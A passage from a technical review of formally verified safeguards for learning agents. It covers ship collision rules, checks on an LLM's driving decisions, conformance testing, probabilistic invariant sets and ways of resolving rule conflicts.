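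The guarantee assumes an exact model without disturbances. The layer also checks the simulated trajectory only at separate points in time, so safety between them depends on smooth motion and a high enough control rate. The tests involved fixed boundaries, with no other traffic and no rules that depend on earlier events. To cover a stop sign, the backup policy would have to steer the combined physical and automaton state to safety, but the automaton state changes in jumps, which the layer's derivatives do not account for.

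## What happened when learned agents were held to traffic rules?

In the ship study by Krasowski and Althoff, the agent must handle another vessel and duties that depend on earlier events. The study covers every stage of the problem, from the legal text to the trained agent. The road studies cover fewer stages, and in some of them the computed set has a much smaller role.

### Collision rules at sea

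The international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, known as COLREGS, give different duties to two ships on a collision course. The give-way vessel has to change course clearly enough for the other ship to notice. The stand-on vessel has to keep its course and speed. Krasowski and Althoff wrote these duties in temporal logic for two power-driven ships on the open sea, with no fixed obstacles or traffic lanes:

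| Situation of the agent's ship | Duty in the formal rules |
|---|---|
| Another ship crosses from the right | Turn right by at least 20° |
| Another ship approaches head-on | Turn right by at least 20° |
| The agent's ship is overtaking another | Turn left or right by at least 20° |
| Another ship crosses from the left or is overtaking | Turn by less than 10° |
| A collision is imminent | Carry out an emergency manoeuvre until the danger is over |

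The emergency rule takes priority over the others, and the stand-on duty comes last. The researchers left out the rule on safe speed because its formal version only sets a fixed maximum, which the simulated ship cannot exceed.

Slightly abbreviated, the crossing rule is

G( *crossing persists* ⇒ F[0, 130 s] *right turn* ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] ¬*collision course* ).

An encounter counts as persistent if it will last 60 s if both ships hold course and speed. The agent's ship then has 130 s to make its turn, and at some point between 60 and 200 s it must no longer be on a collision course.

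Two ships are on a collision course if, at about their present velocities, they would pass within two ship lengths of each other in the next 420 s. If they approach head-on at 5 m/s each, they meet this condition once they are about 4.2 km apart. The emergency test covers only the next 180 s, but it includes every position the other ship could reach by accelerating at up to 0.045 m/s² in any direction. If both ships are 175 m long and the other ship's top speed is assumed to be 10 m/s, the emergency begins at about 2.6 km. That leaves the agent's ship about 160 s to turn away under the ordinary rule.

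### From the rules to a list of actions

Krasowski and Althoff combine the rules in a statechart, which serves as the specification automaton. It has one state for each of the five situations in the table and one for when no rule applies. They prove that two ordinary encounter rules can never apply at once, because each requires the other ship to have a different position or heading. Once a give-way duty begins, the statechart stays in the corresponding state until the ships are off their collision course or an emergency begins. This prevents the ship from abandoning a manoeuvre when its own turn makes the encounter look like a different one.

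The statechart's state determines the mask, which is the list of actions the agent may choose from:

- If no rule applies, the agent may choose any combination of seven accelerations and seven turning rates. These make 49 combinations, although the paper counts the emergency action among the 49.
- As the stand-on vessel, it has one action, which is to hold its course and speed.
- As the give-way vessel, it may choose only turns that begin a verified manoeuvre.
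- In an emergency, a separate controller steers.

The program looks for give-way manoeuvres as follows:

1. It starts with a turn in the required direction that changes the ship's heading by at least 20° within 40 s. Turning rates of 0.012 and 0.018 rad/s achieve this, with changes of 27.5° and 41.3°.
2. It simulates the turn and checks that the ships do not touch during it and are no longer on a collision course at the end. The check enlarges the other ship's outline and assumes that it keeps its course and speed.
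3. If the check fails, the program adds another 40 s, in which the ship either continues the turn or goes straight ahead at a constant or rising speed. After the ship has straightened out, its acceleration stays the same for the rest of the manoeuvre.
4. The search stops at the shortest length for which some manoeuvre passes, or at 200 s.

The restriction in step 3 keeps the search small. With four possible accelerations, each initial turn leads to 17 possible 200 s manoeuvres. If the ship could choose any of the 49 actions in each of the five segments, there would be about 282 million manoeuvres in total.

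The program never computes a winning set, so a verified manoeuvre shows only that the ship can still comply with the rules from its present state, much as a fail-safe plan does for a car. The manoeuvre ends once the ship is no longer on a collision course, and the ship may not be in a state from which it can stay safe forever.

### What the ship study proved

Krasowski and Althoff prove that the statechart represents the formal rules and that an agent restricted to the listed actions obeys those rules. The proof assumes that the model of the agent's ship and the measurements of the other ship are exact, and that no encounter rule applies at the start.

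It also depends on the list never being empty. The search can fail to find a give-way manoeuvre within 200 s, and the proof does not rule this out. The researchers tuned the rule parameters by hand so that encounters begin early enough, but they have not proved that the rules can always be satisfied and leave that to future work. In the terms used for cars, nobody has shown that a give-way duty always begins in a winning state.

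The emergency rule requires an "emergency manoeuvre", which is formally defined as whatever the emergency controller does. A ship that hands over to the controller therefore complies by definition, whether or not it avoids the collision. Krasowski and Althoff acknowledge that they cannot verify this part, because COLREGS does not specify what minimising the risk means.

The emergency controller has three modes. If the other ship is almost astern and still far away, and a short acceleration is certain to resolve the emergency, the agent's ship accelerates. If the other ship is coming from ahead, the agent's ship turns by 90°. Otherwise it steers for a point behind the other ship's stern. It can use much stronger controls than in normal operation, with accelerations of up to 0.24 m/s² instead of 0.048 m/s². These manoeuvres are sensible, and no collisions occurred in the tests, but there is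 no proof that they will always prevent one.

### Two thousand constructed encounters

Dangerous encounters are rare in recorded ship traffic, so Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 of them and used 70% for training and 30% for testing. Each ship started at 3 to 7 m/s, 2 to 3.5 km from the point of closest approach. The agent controlled a 175 m container ship that had to reach an area 400 m long and 60 m wide, about 4.5 km away. The other ship followed a nearly straight course at a nearly constant speed and did not react to the agent's ship.

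The researchers trained three types of agent with PPO. All received 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for a collision, with smaller terms for progress, speed and straying from the direct route. The baseline agent trained on these terms alone. The rule-reward agent also had a penalty based on the collision rules, and the masked agent had both the penalty and the mask. Each type was trained ten times, with different random seeds, for three million steps.

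The agents' 27 observations do not include the statechart's state. Two situations with identical observations can therefore have different masks, which may make learning harder for the masked agent.

The test results, averaged over the ten seeds, were:

| Agent | Goal reached | Episodes with a collision | Violations per episode | Mean episode length | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
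| Baseline | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 566 s | – |
| Rule-reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 544 s | – |
| Baseline, mask added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 678 s | 10.06% |
| Rule-reward, mask added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 702 s | 9.96% |
| Masked during training | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 647 s | 6.18% |

The zero violations were expected from the proof, so they mainly confirm that the program worked as intended. The zero collisions are new information. If every agent ran each of the 600 test encounters once, the masked agents completed 6,000 episodes without a collision, while the rule-reward agents had 171 collisions. The masked agents also had no collisions during training, while the two types without a mask collided in about 5% of episodes, a rate that hardly fell.

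A stand-on ship adds one violation for every 10 s step in which it fails in its duty, but a give-way ship adds only one for each encounter in which it fails to manoeuvre properly. One long stand-on encounter can therefore add more violations than several missed manoeuvres.

The masked agent reached its goal 4.4 percentage points less often than the rule-reward agent, and its episodes were 19% longer. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the task is harder because the ship often has to finish an avoidance manoeuvre before it can steer freely again. The masked agent reached almost as many goals as the baseline agent.

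Adding the mask only after training nearly halved the rule-reward agent's success rate, from 90.7% to 47.6%. The researchers attribute the drop to the mask leading the agent into states it had seldom or never visited in training. The rule-reward agent's emergency controller also had to act more often than the masked agent's.

The evaluation was stricter in one respect because the other ship did not react to the agent's ship. When the agent's ship was the stand-on vessel, the other ship kept going despite its duty to give way, and the agent usually had to hold its course until the emergency test took over. The results therefore include many cases in which the other ship broke the rules by doing nothing, but none in which it turned unpredictably or steered towards the agent's ship, which would strain the emergency controller most.

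### Forty-nine recorded encounters

To see whether the agents could handle real traffic, Krasowski and Althoff searched a month of position data from three areas off the US coast. They found 49 encounters in which two ships came within 5 km of each other and their paths crossed. In each, an agent took the place of one ship, starting about 2 km before the closest approach.

| Agent | Goal reached | Episodes with a collision | Violations per episode | Steps under emergency control |
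|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 | – |
| Rule-reward | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 | – |
| Baseline, mask added after training | 78.3% | 0% | 0 | 2.35% |
| Rule-reward, mask added after training | 82.4% | 0% | 0 | 1.84% |
| Masked during training | 78.2% | 0% | 0 | 2.98% |

The rule-reward agent now lost only 2.3 percentage points when the mask was added after training. It reached slightly more goals than the agent trained with the mask, although the difference was not statistically significant. Recorded encounters were less critical than constructed ones, so the mask interfered less and the agents stayed closer to their learned behavior. Training with the mask clearly helped only in the demanding encounters.

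These data provide little evidence about collisions. Ten agents and 49 encounters make 490 runs, so a collision rate of 0.41% is two collisions, and the difference between two and none could easily be chance. The rule term in the reward did not help here either, since the rule-reward agent broke slightly more rules than the baseline.

### Road agents with a collision guarantee

Earlier research on road vehicles had already trained agents with hard guarantees, but mostly against collisions. In 2022, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff used invariably safe braking sets to restrict an agent driving in a city. Krasowski and Althoff classify this study as action masking, the method they use for ships. Krasowski's dissertation groups it with her work on collision avoidance and puts the ship study in a separate part on temporal logic. In 2023, Wang and Althoff's safety layer provided such a guarantee for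 continuous actions. In both studies, the sets guarantee that the car can avoid collisions if other traffic moves as assumed, but not that it will obey the other traffic rules.

Krasowski reports in her dissertation that her safeguarded agents typically learned about as fast as agents with a safety term in the reward, or faster. The training curves of the safeguarded ship agents rose at a similar rate but ended slightly lower.

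### Checking a language model's driving decisions

*SanDRA*, by Lin and colleagues, went further towards formal traffic rules on the road. It uses a language model to make decisions and reachable sets to check them. The model ranks pairs of actions, each combining a speed action (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right), which gives 12 possible pairs. SanDRA expresses "decelerate" as the formula G(a < −0.2 m/s²), where a is the car's acceleration.

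In the intersection scene described earlier, the choice to slow down and stay in lane also passed when the program allowed for every predicted movement of the other vehicles. The researchers then added three German traffic rules to the formula. These require a safe distance, forbid abrupt braking without a reason, and set the speed limit. But with these rules, the reachable set became empty because the car was going too fast to keep the safe distance without braking abruptly. The program therefore switched to a fail-safe plan that stopped the car.

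Lin and colleagues first tested single decisions in 800 recorded city scenes. At least one of GPT-4o's first three choices passed the check in 99.8% of scenes on average. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Qwen3, on recorded motorway driving, the first choice alone passed in more than 99% of scenes. These checks used the recorded movements of other vehicles. They excluded the traffic rules because many of the human drivers had broken them, so the figures measure only how often the model avoided a predicted collision.

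The check took 0.033 s on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 s to respond and Qwen3 took 0.67 s. Even checking all 12 pairs took less time than a response from either model. Adding the three rules to the model's prompt made it only slightly easier to find a safe action, so the researchers left them out of the standard prompt for that test and relied on the formal check.

They then let the system drive in a motorway simulator and compared it with DiLu, a driving agent that also uses a language model but has no formal check. Each version drove 30 times in each of three settings, using ten different starting scenes. The table gives the results for four lanes of dense traffic, where each run lasted at most 30 steps:

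| Version | Runs without a collision | Steps that kept all three rules | Distance in completed runs | Fail-safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | – |
| Likely movements, no rules in the check | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| Likely movements, with rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| Set-based prediction, no rules | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| Set-based prediction, with rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

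The two versions with set-based prediction had no collisions in any setting. Predicting only the most likely movements was less reliable, because the protection a reachable set gives depends on the prediction behind it. With this kind of prediction, the version without rules avoided collisions in 83.3% of runs in lighter traffic, compared with 93.3% for DiLu.

Including the rules raised the number of fully compliant steps from 14.1 to 20.9 of 30, but almost a third of the steps still broke a rule. One reason is that most scenes began with the car already closer to the vehicle ahead than the rules allow, so no controller could have complied from the start. The ship study avoided this problem by assuming that every encounter began before any rule applied. In *SanDRA*, the car often had to brake for the first few steps to open a gap, which also explains many of the fail-safe steps and much of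 the lost distance.

Another reason is that the method filters out decisions that would break a rule under the predicted movements of other vehicles, but does not guarantee compliance. A non-empty outer approximation does not prove that the car can comply. *SanDRA* uses set-based prediction only to exclude collisions and checks the traffic rules against the most likely movements of other vehicles, so an unexpected but lawful manoeuvre can lead to a violation.

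The collision results also do not fully test the guarantee. The simulator had no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin and colleagues used a stronger version of its "slower" action instead of a verified fail-safe trajectory. Their set-based prediction also looked only 1.6 s ahead. Ninety runs without a collision are encouraging, but they come from only ten starting scenes in each setting.

### A reachable set used to narrow the search

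Huang, Li and colleagues use a reachable set to correct a learned trajectory, then optimise the corrected trajectory. They remove from the set the places where other vehicles are likely to be. To find these places, they estimate a normal distribution for each vehicle's position at each future time and exclude the region around the mean. A more aggressive driver can choose to exclude a smaller region.

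The excluded region also becomes narrower relative to the uncertainty for times further ahead. With the parameters in their example, the other vehicle has, under the model, about a 10% chance of being outside the region's sideways limits after one second and about a 38% chance after three. The remaining set contains places that are less likely to be occupied, which is useful for a planner but does not rule out a collision.

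The set narrows the search at the projection stage, but the final optimisation loosens the limits by replacing each constraint g ≤ 0 with a cost q₁ exp(q₂g), where q₁ and q₂ are positive constants. This cost rises steeply as the trajectory leaves the set but stays finite, so the optimiser can still choose a trajectory outside the set if it is better in other ways.

The researchers report three simulated scenes. When two vehicles drove side by side, optimisation reduced the largest jerk from 6 to 4 m/s³. Around a static obstacle, it kept the car 4.38 m from the obstacle's centre and took 0.098 s, while another optimiser kept the car 3.91 m away and took 0.072 s. In a merge with recorded traffic from the US 101 motorway, the planned trajectory averaged 16.3 m/s with a largest jerk of 5.8 m/s³, compared with 11.0 m/s and 12.0 m/s³ for a conventional planner.

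These figures show smoother and faster trajectories, but they can't be used to estimate how often the method would prevent a violation, because the set has so few scenes and no traffic rules.

### A learned warning of later violations

A winning set would reveal violations beyond a planner's horizon, but finding one takes a lot of computation. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a critic network to estimate the later consequences, and uses a conventional motion planner in place of the actor. The planner generates trajectories that the car can drive without a predicted collision, then chooses the one with the lowest cost. A high estimate from the critic lowers a trajectory's cost.

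The critic's reward is the robustness score of a traffic rule, plus a reward for progress. The researchers trained it separately on three German motorway rules. One requires a safe distance, and one forbids driving faster than traffic in the lanes to the left, with exceptions such as congestion. The third, which they formalised themselves, requires the car to be in the rightmost lane when it passes a no-overtaking sign. They used 100 recorded scenes and placed a sign at a random position in each, because the recordings contained none.

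The critic gave earlier warning of violations of the sign rule. A car overtaking a long truck breaks no rule until it reaches the sign, but by then it may be unable to return to the right lane. With a sign at 300 m, the score of a planner without the critic began to fall at 250 m, while the critic's estimate began to fall at about 230 m. The estimate fell earlier in the left lane, where the car needs more time to move over.

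This is the right pattern, but the comparison is uneven. The planner without the critic could detect signs only up to 50 m away, while the critic received the distance to signs up to 100 m away, so some of the earlier warning may come from the longer range. The extra 20 m is also small, because a car at 25 m/s needs 250 m to gain 30 m on a truck travelling at 22 m/s. If the car is still beside the truck when the warning begins, it can't finish overtaking before the sign.

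Of the other two rules, the critic learned the one on safe distance better. Its predictions for that rule came to explain about 90% of the variation in returns, and it marked larger areas behind other vehicles as risky than the immediate rule score did. Its estimates for the rule on faster driving remained volatile, which Huang, Mair and colleagues attribute to complex interactions between vehicles.

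They conclude that their method outperforms the planner without a critic, but their evidence is training curves and maps of the estimates. They do not report how often either planner broke a rule, so the tests do not show whether the critic prevents violations.

Even a perfectly trained critic of this kind would differ from the value function of a winning set, because it estimates a discounted sum of scores, in which good steps can make up for bad ones. Without discounting, nine steps with a margin of 0.5 and one with a margin of −1 add up to 3.5, although the trajectory breaks the rule. The value function in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability takes the smallest margin, −1, which reveals the violation. The planner also weighs the critic's estimate against comfort and progress, so the estimate can penalize a trajectory that breaks the rule but can't rule it out.

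## When does the guarantee fail, and what should the agent do then?

Suppose the model of our car assumes braking at 5 m/s², but worn brakes give only 4 m/s², as on the wet road earlier. The computed set v² ≤ 100 + 10d then contains states from which the car cannot avoid breaking the limit. A safeguard based on this set lets the agent hold a speed of 20 m/s until the car is 30 m from the sign. The car then brakes fully but still passes the sign at 12.6 m/s.

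The calculation was correct for the model. The car's behavior before the 30 m mark could not have revealed the model's error, because a car that holds its speed provides no information about its brakes. The designer therefore has to find the error beforehand.

### Testing the model against recordings

Engineers look for such errors with conformance testing. They record measurements from the real machine, compute the model's reachable sets for the same starting states and inputs, and check whether these sets contain the measurements. If a measurement lies outside, they enlarge the set W of disturbances until the reachable sets contain it.

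*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) defines a model as reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains the real system's reachable set at every time step and in every possible test case. This condition is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over from the model to the real system. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that if a conformant model's reachable sets avoid all unsafe states, the real system does too.

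A very large W would satisfy the condition but leave no winning states. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) therefore uses optimisation to find the smallest reachable sets that still contain all the measurements.

Suppose three full-braking tests of our car give 4.8, 4.5 and 4.1 m/s². If the model is 5 + w and W is centred on zero, W has to extend from −0.9 to 0.9. The winning set shrinks to v² ≤ 100 + 8.2d, and the car needs 36.6 m at 20 m/s. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) applies this approach to a pole on a cart, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor. The program attributes the whole mismatch to W and changes only its width, keeping the centre the designer chose. With a centre of −0.55, a half-width of 0.35 would have been enough for our car. The extra width makes no difference at the speed-limit sign, where only the weakest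 braking counts, but it would if the car had to stop within a metre of a line.

For rules with memory, it is not enough to check at each step that the model's reachable set contains the recorded state. Suppose a model includes only drivers who signal throughout or not at all, and a recorded driver signals for two seconds and then stops. The recording passes the test because the reachable set contains both "signalling" and "not signalling" at every step, yet no trajectory of the model switches the signal off. The model could therefore be used to prove that a driver who has started to signal will continue, although the recorded driver stopped. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) defines a stricter condition, trace conformance, under which the model must be able to reproduce each recorded sequence as a whole. If the recordings contain the full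 state, checking each pair of successive states is enough, because the model can be restarted from every measured state.

The definition of conformance covers all possible test cases, but engineers have only a finite number of recordings. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* acknowledges that conformance can be checked for the given samples but not proved in general. If conditions stay the same and each braking test is equally likely to be the weakest, the chance that the next one is weaker than all n before it is 1/(n + 1), which is 25% after three tests and 1% after 99. These figures do not apply to wet roads if all the tests were done on dry ones, however many there were.

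*Staying on Spec* (2026) reports such a check for a vessel in waves. The researchers had computed reachable sets from disturbances measured in experiments, and compared the assumed range with the disturbances in 60 trials. Two trials fell outside it. A proof that relies on the assumed range does not cover those two trials, although the vessel may still have stayed within its reachable sets, because the method builds them around worst-case behaviour. Two in 60 is also compatible with a true rate of about one in ten.

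Models of other traffic need the same test. In their ship study, Krasowski and Althoff point out that formal safety requires conformant limits on the other ship's speed and acceleration. They set the acceleration limit to 0.045 m/s². A ship travelling at 5 m/s and turning at 0.012 rad/s, the gentler of the agent's own give-way turns, has a sideways acceleration of 0.06 m/s², which is above this limit. Another ship that gave way as the agent does could therefore leave the area the emergency test predicts. This did not affect the constructed encounters, because the other ship hardly manoeuvred in them.

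### Errors in sensing

An inexact sensor has the same effect as a wrong model, because the program does its calculation for a state that the car is not in. If the error has a known bound, the program can require every state consistent with the measurement to be acceptable. Suppose the car may be 0.5 m closer to the sign than measured and 0.3 m/s faster. At a measured speed of 20 m/s, it has to start braking at a measured distance of 31.7 m instead of 30 m. If the model includes an equation for the measured output, conformance testing can cover the machine and its sensor errors together.

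If a rule has memory, a brief measurement error can have a lasting effect. Suppose the speed sensor reads zero at any speed below 0.1 m/s. A car that rolls towards a stop line at 0.09 m/s for three seconds moves 27 cm, but the specification automaton records a completed wait. From then on, the program lets the car cross the line, even if later measurements are exact.

A more conservative program would track every automaton state that fits the measurements and accept only actions that comply in all of them. With this sensor, however, the measurements could never establish that the car had waited, so the car would never cross. The designer therefore has to define "standing" with a tolerance that the sensor can confirm.

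Bounds of this kind don't help if the sensors miss a stop sign or another ship altogether.

### Reachable sets without equations of motion

If no trustworthy model exists, a program can compute sets directly from recordings. An early example for learning agents is the work of Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*. They recorded 500 time steps in which a robot moved at random in an empty space. To predict one step of a plan, their program then does the following:

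1. It fits a linear model to the recorded transitions, centred on the current state and action.
2. It finds the largest errors of this model on the recordings and enlarges the predicted set accordingly.
3. It enlarges the set again to cover states between the recorded ones. The amount is proportional to Lδ, where δ measures the gaps between the recorded points and L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much the next state can change when the present state and action change.
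4. It adds a known bound on the noise.

If the resulting sets touch an obstacle, the program adjusts the plan. Every accepted plan ends with the robot at a standstill. Selim and colleagues prove that the robot never collides, using the same induction as for fail-safe trajectories. The guarantee is deterministic, but it requires strong assumptions: the noise must stay within the known bound, obstacles must be static and perfectly sensed, and the robot must be able to stop and remain stopped.

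The values of L and δ also have to be right, and this is the hardest assumption to check. Selim and colleagues estimate L from the recordings, but the steepest change between recorded points can be smaller than the steepest change anywhere. Five hundred recorded points is also a small sample. One of their test robots has four state variables and two inputs, so a grid of 500 points would have fewer than three values per variable. Such sparse sampling hardly matters for that robot, because its motion is linear, but it could for a drone. They found 500 steps sufficient in practice and left a formal analysis for later.

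Their simulations gave these collision rates:

| Robot | No safeguard | Three other safe-learning methods | Black-box reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 48% | 0 to 7.3% | 0% |
| Quadrotor | 59% | 0 to 9.2% | 0% |
| Point on a circular path | 11.4% | 0 to 4.9% | 0% |
| Six-rotor drone in wind | 63% | 2 to 14% | 0% |

The wind had a constant speed and direction, and the recordings for the six-rotor drone also came from windy conditions. The test therefore does not show what would happen if the wind changed after the recordings were made.

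### Invariant sets that hold with a probability

If disturbances have no useful bound, a set may still keep the system safe with high probability. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) compute (N, ε)-probabilistic controlled invariant sets. From every state in such a set, some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε.

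The calculation resembles the one for exact winning sets. For a candidate set Ω, let pⱼ(x) be the best probability of staying in Ω from step j to step N. It is 0 outside Ω. Inside Ω, p_N = 1 and

pⱼ(x) = maxₐ E[pⱼ₊₁(x')].

The program removes the states where p₀ is below 1 − ε and repeats this until no such states remain. Since the transition probabilities are unknown, it estimates each expected value from data and subtracts a margin, which is larger where data are scarce.

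The guarantee involves two probabilities. The confidence level η is a lower bound on the probability that the data lead to a valid verdict about the set. The tolerance ε allows the system some probability of leaving even a valid set. A program that searches for a large set will tend to select sets that look safe only by chance in its data, so Hashimoto and colleagues use one dataset to find the set and an independent one to certify it.

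The guarantee weakens as the horizon grows. With N = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set for 100 steps is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To guarantee a 99% probability over 4,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.0000025.

The theory also assumes a finite number of actions and a linear Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities are linear combinations of known features of the state and action. The learning procedure needs a safe set to start from.

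In the test, a simulated car had to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to reach the top, while staying within a permitted range of positions and speeds. With DQN, a standard learning algorithm, the safeguard raised the number of entirely safe training runs from 9 to 30 out of 30, each 4,000 steps long. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28. With another algorithm, SARSA, the safeguard improved safety by the same amount, but runs reaching the goal fell from 23 to 20. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the restrictions near the edge of the set made it harder to gain momentum.

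These results are encouraging, but they do not test the theorem, because the researchers treated the confidence margin as a tuning parameter and the simulated car violates the linearity assumption. The theory requires the probability of landing in a given region to change gradually as the starting state changes. The car's next state follows exactly from its present state and action, so that probability jumps between 0 and 1.

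### Neural approximations

A neural network can replace the grid that stores the value function of a winning set. In *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid, then train a network to reproduce the values. Training penalizes the network for placing a losing state inside the set or too close to its edge. For a task with several goals in no fixed order, they compute a set for every possible order and take the union.

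In one simulated task, a point had to spend five seconds in one of two regions, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Computing the sets took 39.5 s on the grid and 0.038 s with the network. In a test of 100 random starting states, the planner and controller found a trajectory from every state inside the computed set and from none outside it.

This gives no guarantee, not even a probabilistic one. The penalty makes the network less likely to accept losing states but cannot rule it out. Few random starts lie near the edge of the set, where errors are most likely, and 100 correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of about 3% even among random starts. The method also assumes no disturbances. It still needs the grid solution for training, so it makes the sets faster to use but does not make them possible for larger systems.

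### When no action complies

Even with an exact model, the safe action set can be empty because the rules conflict. Krasowski and Althoff point out that three ships sometimes cannot satisfy the collision rules at sea (COLREGS), although two can. Suppose one ship crosses from the right and another from the left. Under the formal rules, the agent's ship has to turn by at least 20° for the first and by less than 10° for the second. COLREGS does not specify which duty takes priority. Krasowski and Althoff therefore limit their study to two ships and suggest extending the rules.

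Designers can respond to such conflicts in several ways:

| Response | What it can still guarantee | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered rulebook | The highest-ranked rules that the agent can keep together | Lower-ranked rules |
| Least-violation planning | The smallest violation within the plan, by a chosen measure | Compliance with any particular rule |
| Learned exceptions | Nothing | All hard guarantees, including collision avoidance |
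| Emergency controller | Whatever someone has proved about the controller | The ordinary rules while it is active |
| Recovery-based shielding | Compliance with a chosen probability | Certainty |

A rulebook, introduced by Censi and colleagues in 2019, is a set of rules ranked by priority. The car that is 50 m from the sign at 20 m/s cannot both meet the speed limit and keep its braking at or below 2 m/s², so the ranking determines which rule it follows. If the speed limit ranks first, the car can comply by braking at a steady 3 m/s². If the braking rule ranks first, the car brakes at 2 m/s² and passes the sign at 14.1 m/s, which is above the limit.

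To keep a guarantee, a program can compute the winning set for the first rule, then for the first two rules together, and so on. It then uses the longest list of rules whose winning set contains the current state.

Krasowski and Althoff rank the duty to give way above the duty to hold course, but they made this ranking for encounters with a single other ship, whose change of course can turn the agent's ship from the stand-on vessel into the give-way vessel. If the ranking were applied to two other ships, the agent's ship would turn for the one on its right and break its duty to hold course for the other. Extending the ranking this way would be the designer's decision, with no basis in COLREGS. It also would not resolve a conflict between two give-way duties, because these all have the same rank.

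Least-violation planning compares plans by how badly they break the rules, instead of ranking the rules. Choi and colleagues mention planners that relax a signal temporal logic formula as little as possible. Suppose our car brakes steadily and the planner minimises a weighted sum of the excess speed at the sign and the excess braking. The best plan is then always one of the two extremes. The car brakes at 3 m/s² unless an excess of 1 m/s² in braking counts more than 4.1 times as much as an excess of 1 m/s in speed. In this example, the weights therefore have the same effect as ranking the rules. In general, though, weights allow many small violations to outweigh a serious one, which a strict ranking does not.

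### Exceptions that the agent learns

Some apparent conflicts are exceptions that the law already provides for. German traffic rules generally forbid crossing a solid line but allow it in some situations, such as when an obstacle blocks the car's lane. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin et al., 2024) trains agents to recognise when such an exception applies, using a reward that incorporates the rulebook. Near an obstacle, the penalties for leaving the lane or the road fall to a tenth of their normal value, while the penalty for a collision stays the same.

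The best agent, which planned trajectories and used the rulebook, completed most of 1,000 simulated scenes with a blocked lane, but not all. Its most common mistake was returning to its own lane too early. Most of the improvement came from planning trajectories instead of choosing control commands directly. The rulebook improved the results further, but had no clear effect on its own.

The rules affect only the reward, so the agent can still break any of them, including the one against collisions. The simulator also alerted the program when an obstacle was near, whereas a real car would have to detect the obstacle itself.

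Alternatively, the designer can write the exception into the specification, as G( *in lane* ∨ *lane blocked* ). A safeguard could then enforce the lane rule whenever the lane is not blocked. This gives up no guarantee, but the designer must anticipate the exception and have a reliable predicate for a blocked lane.

### Emergency control and recovery

An emergency controller takes over when the ordinary rules no longer prevent a collision. On roads, its plan can end in a state that is safe for all future time. COLREGS does not define such a state, which is one reason Krasowski and Althoff could not verify their controller. To discourage its use, they deducted half a point from the reward for each step under emergency control. The controller would need to be redesigned for three ships, because it steers behind the stern of one ship without considering where the third is.

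Recovery-based shielding hands control to a backup policy when the risk of a violation becomes too high. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) apply it to regular safety properties, which are rules whose violations a finite automaton can recognise after finitely many steps. They train two policies on pairs of physical and automaton states. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule.

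At step t, the program estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If this risk is below a threshold εₜ, the program accepts the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts. The thresholds for all steps add up to at most ε. Goodall and Belardinelli state that this keeps the total probability of a violation to at most ε if the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε.

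This leaves out part of the risk. Suppose ε is 1%, with thresholds of 0.1% for the first step and 0.9% for the second. At the first step, every action has a 0.89% chance of breaking the rule. The program rejects the proposed action, but the backup policy has to take the same risk. At the second step, the program accepts another action with a 0.89% risk, although the backup policy would have carried no risk. The total risk is almost 1.8%. The general bound is 2ε, or ε if the initial risk is below the first threshold.

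When the guarantee begins depends on what the program knows:

- If it knows the transition probabilities, the guarantee applies from the first step of training.
- If it estimates them, it first has to try every action in every state many times. With 100 states, a horizon of 10 steps and an error tolerance of 1%, the formula gives about 100 million tries for each state and action, before a constant and a logarithmic factor.
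- If it learns the risk directly without a model, the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited training.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the version with known probabilities on four small tasks. It exceeded the required probability of compliance in three. In the fourth it reached 95.1%, and the shortfall from the required 96% was within the reported uncertainty. It earned more reward in all four than ProbShield, another method that needs the transition probabilities. They also trained an agent with a learned model to play *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which took an automaton with 31 states. The agent had a low rate of violations and scored more than the comparison methods, but any guarantee in this game depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

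This kind of backup policy does not help once compliance is impossible. For our car at 20 m/s and 25 m from the sign, every action leads to a violation with probability 1, so a policy that minimises only this probability does not favour braking over any other action.

The value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability still distinguishes between the actions, because it measures the size of the violation. Full braking gives a smallest margin of −2.2 m/s, while holding the speed gives −10 m/s, so a controller that maximises the margin brakes fully. The car slows to 10 m/s five metres past the sign, where its physical state is in the winning set again. But the specification automaton has no transition after a violation, so the designer also has to define the state from which the automaton resumes. Otherwise the safeguard would have no acceptable action for the rest of the journey.
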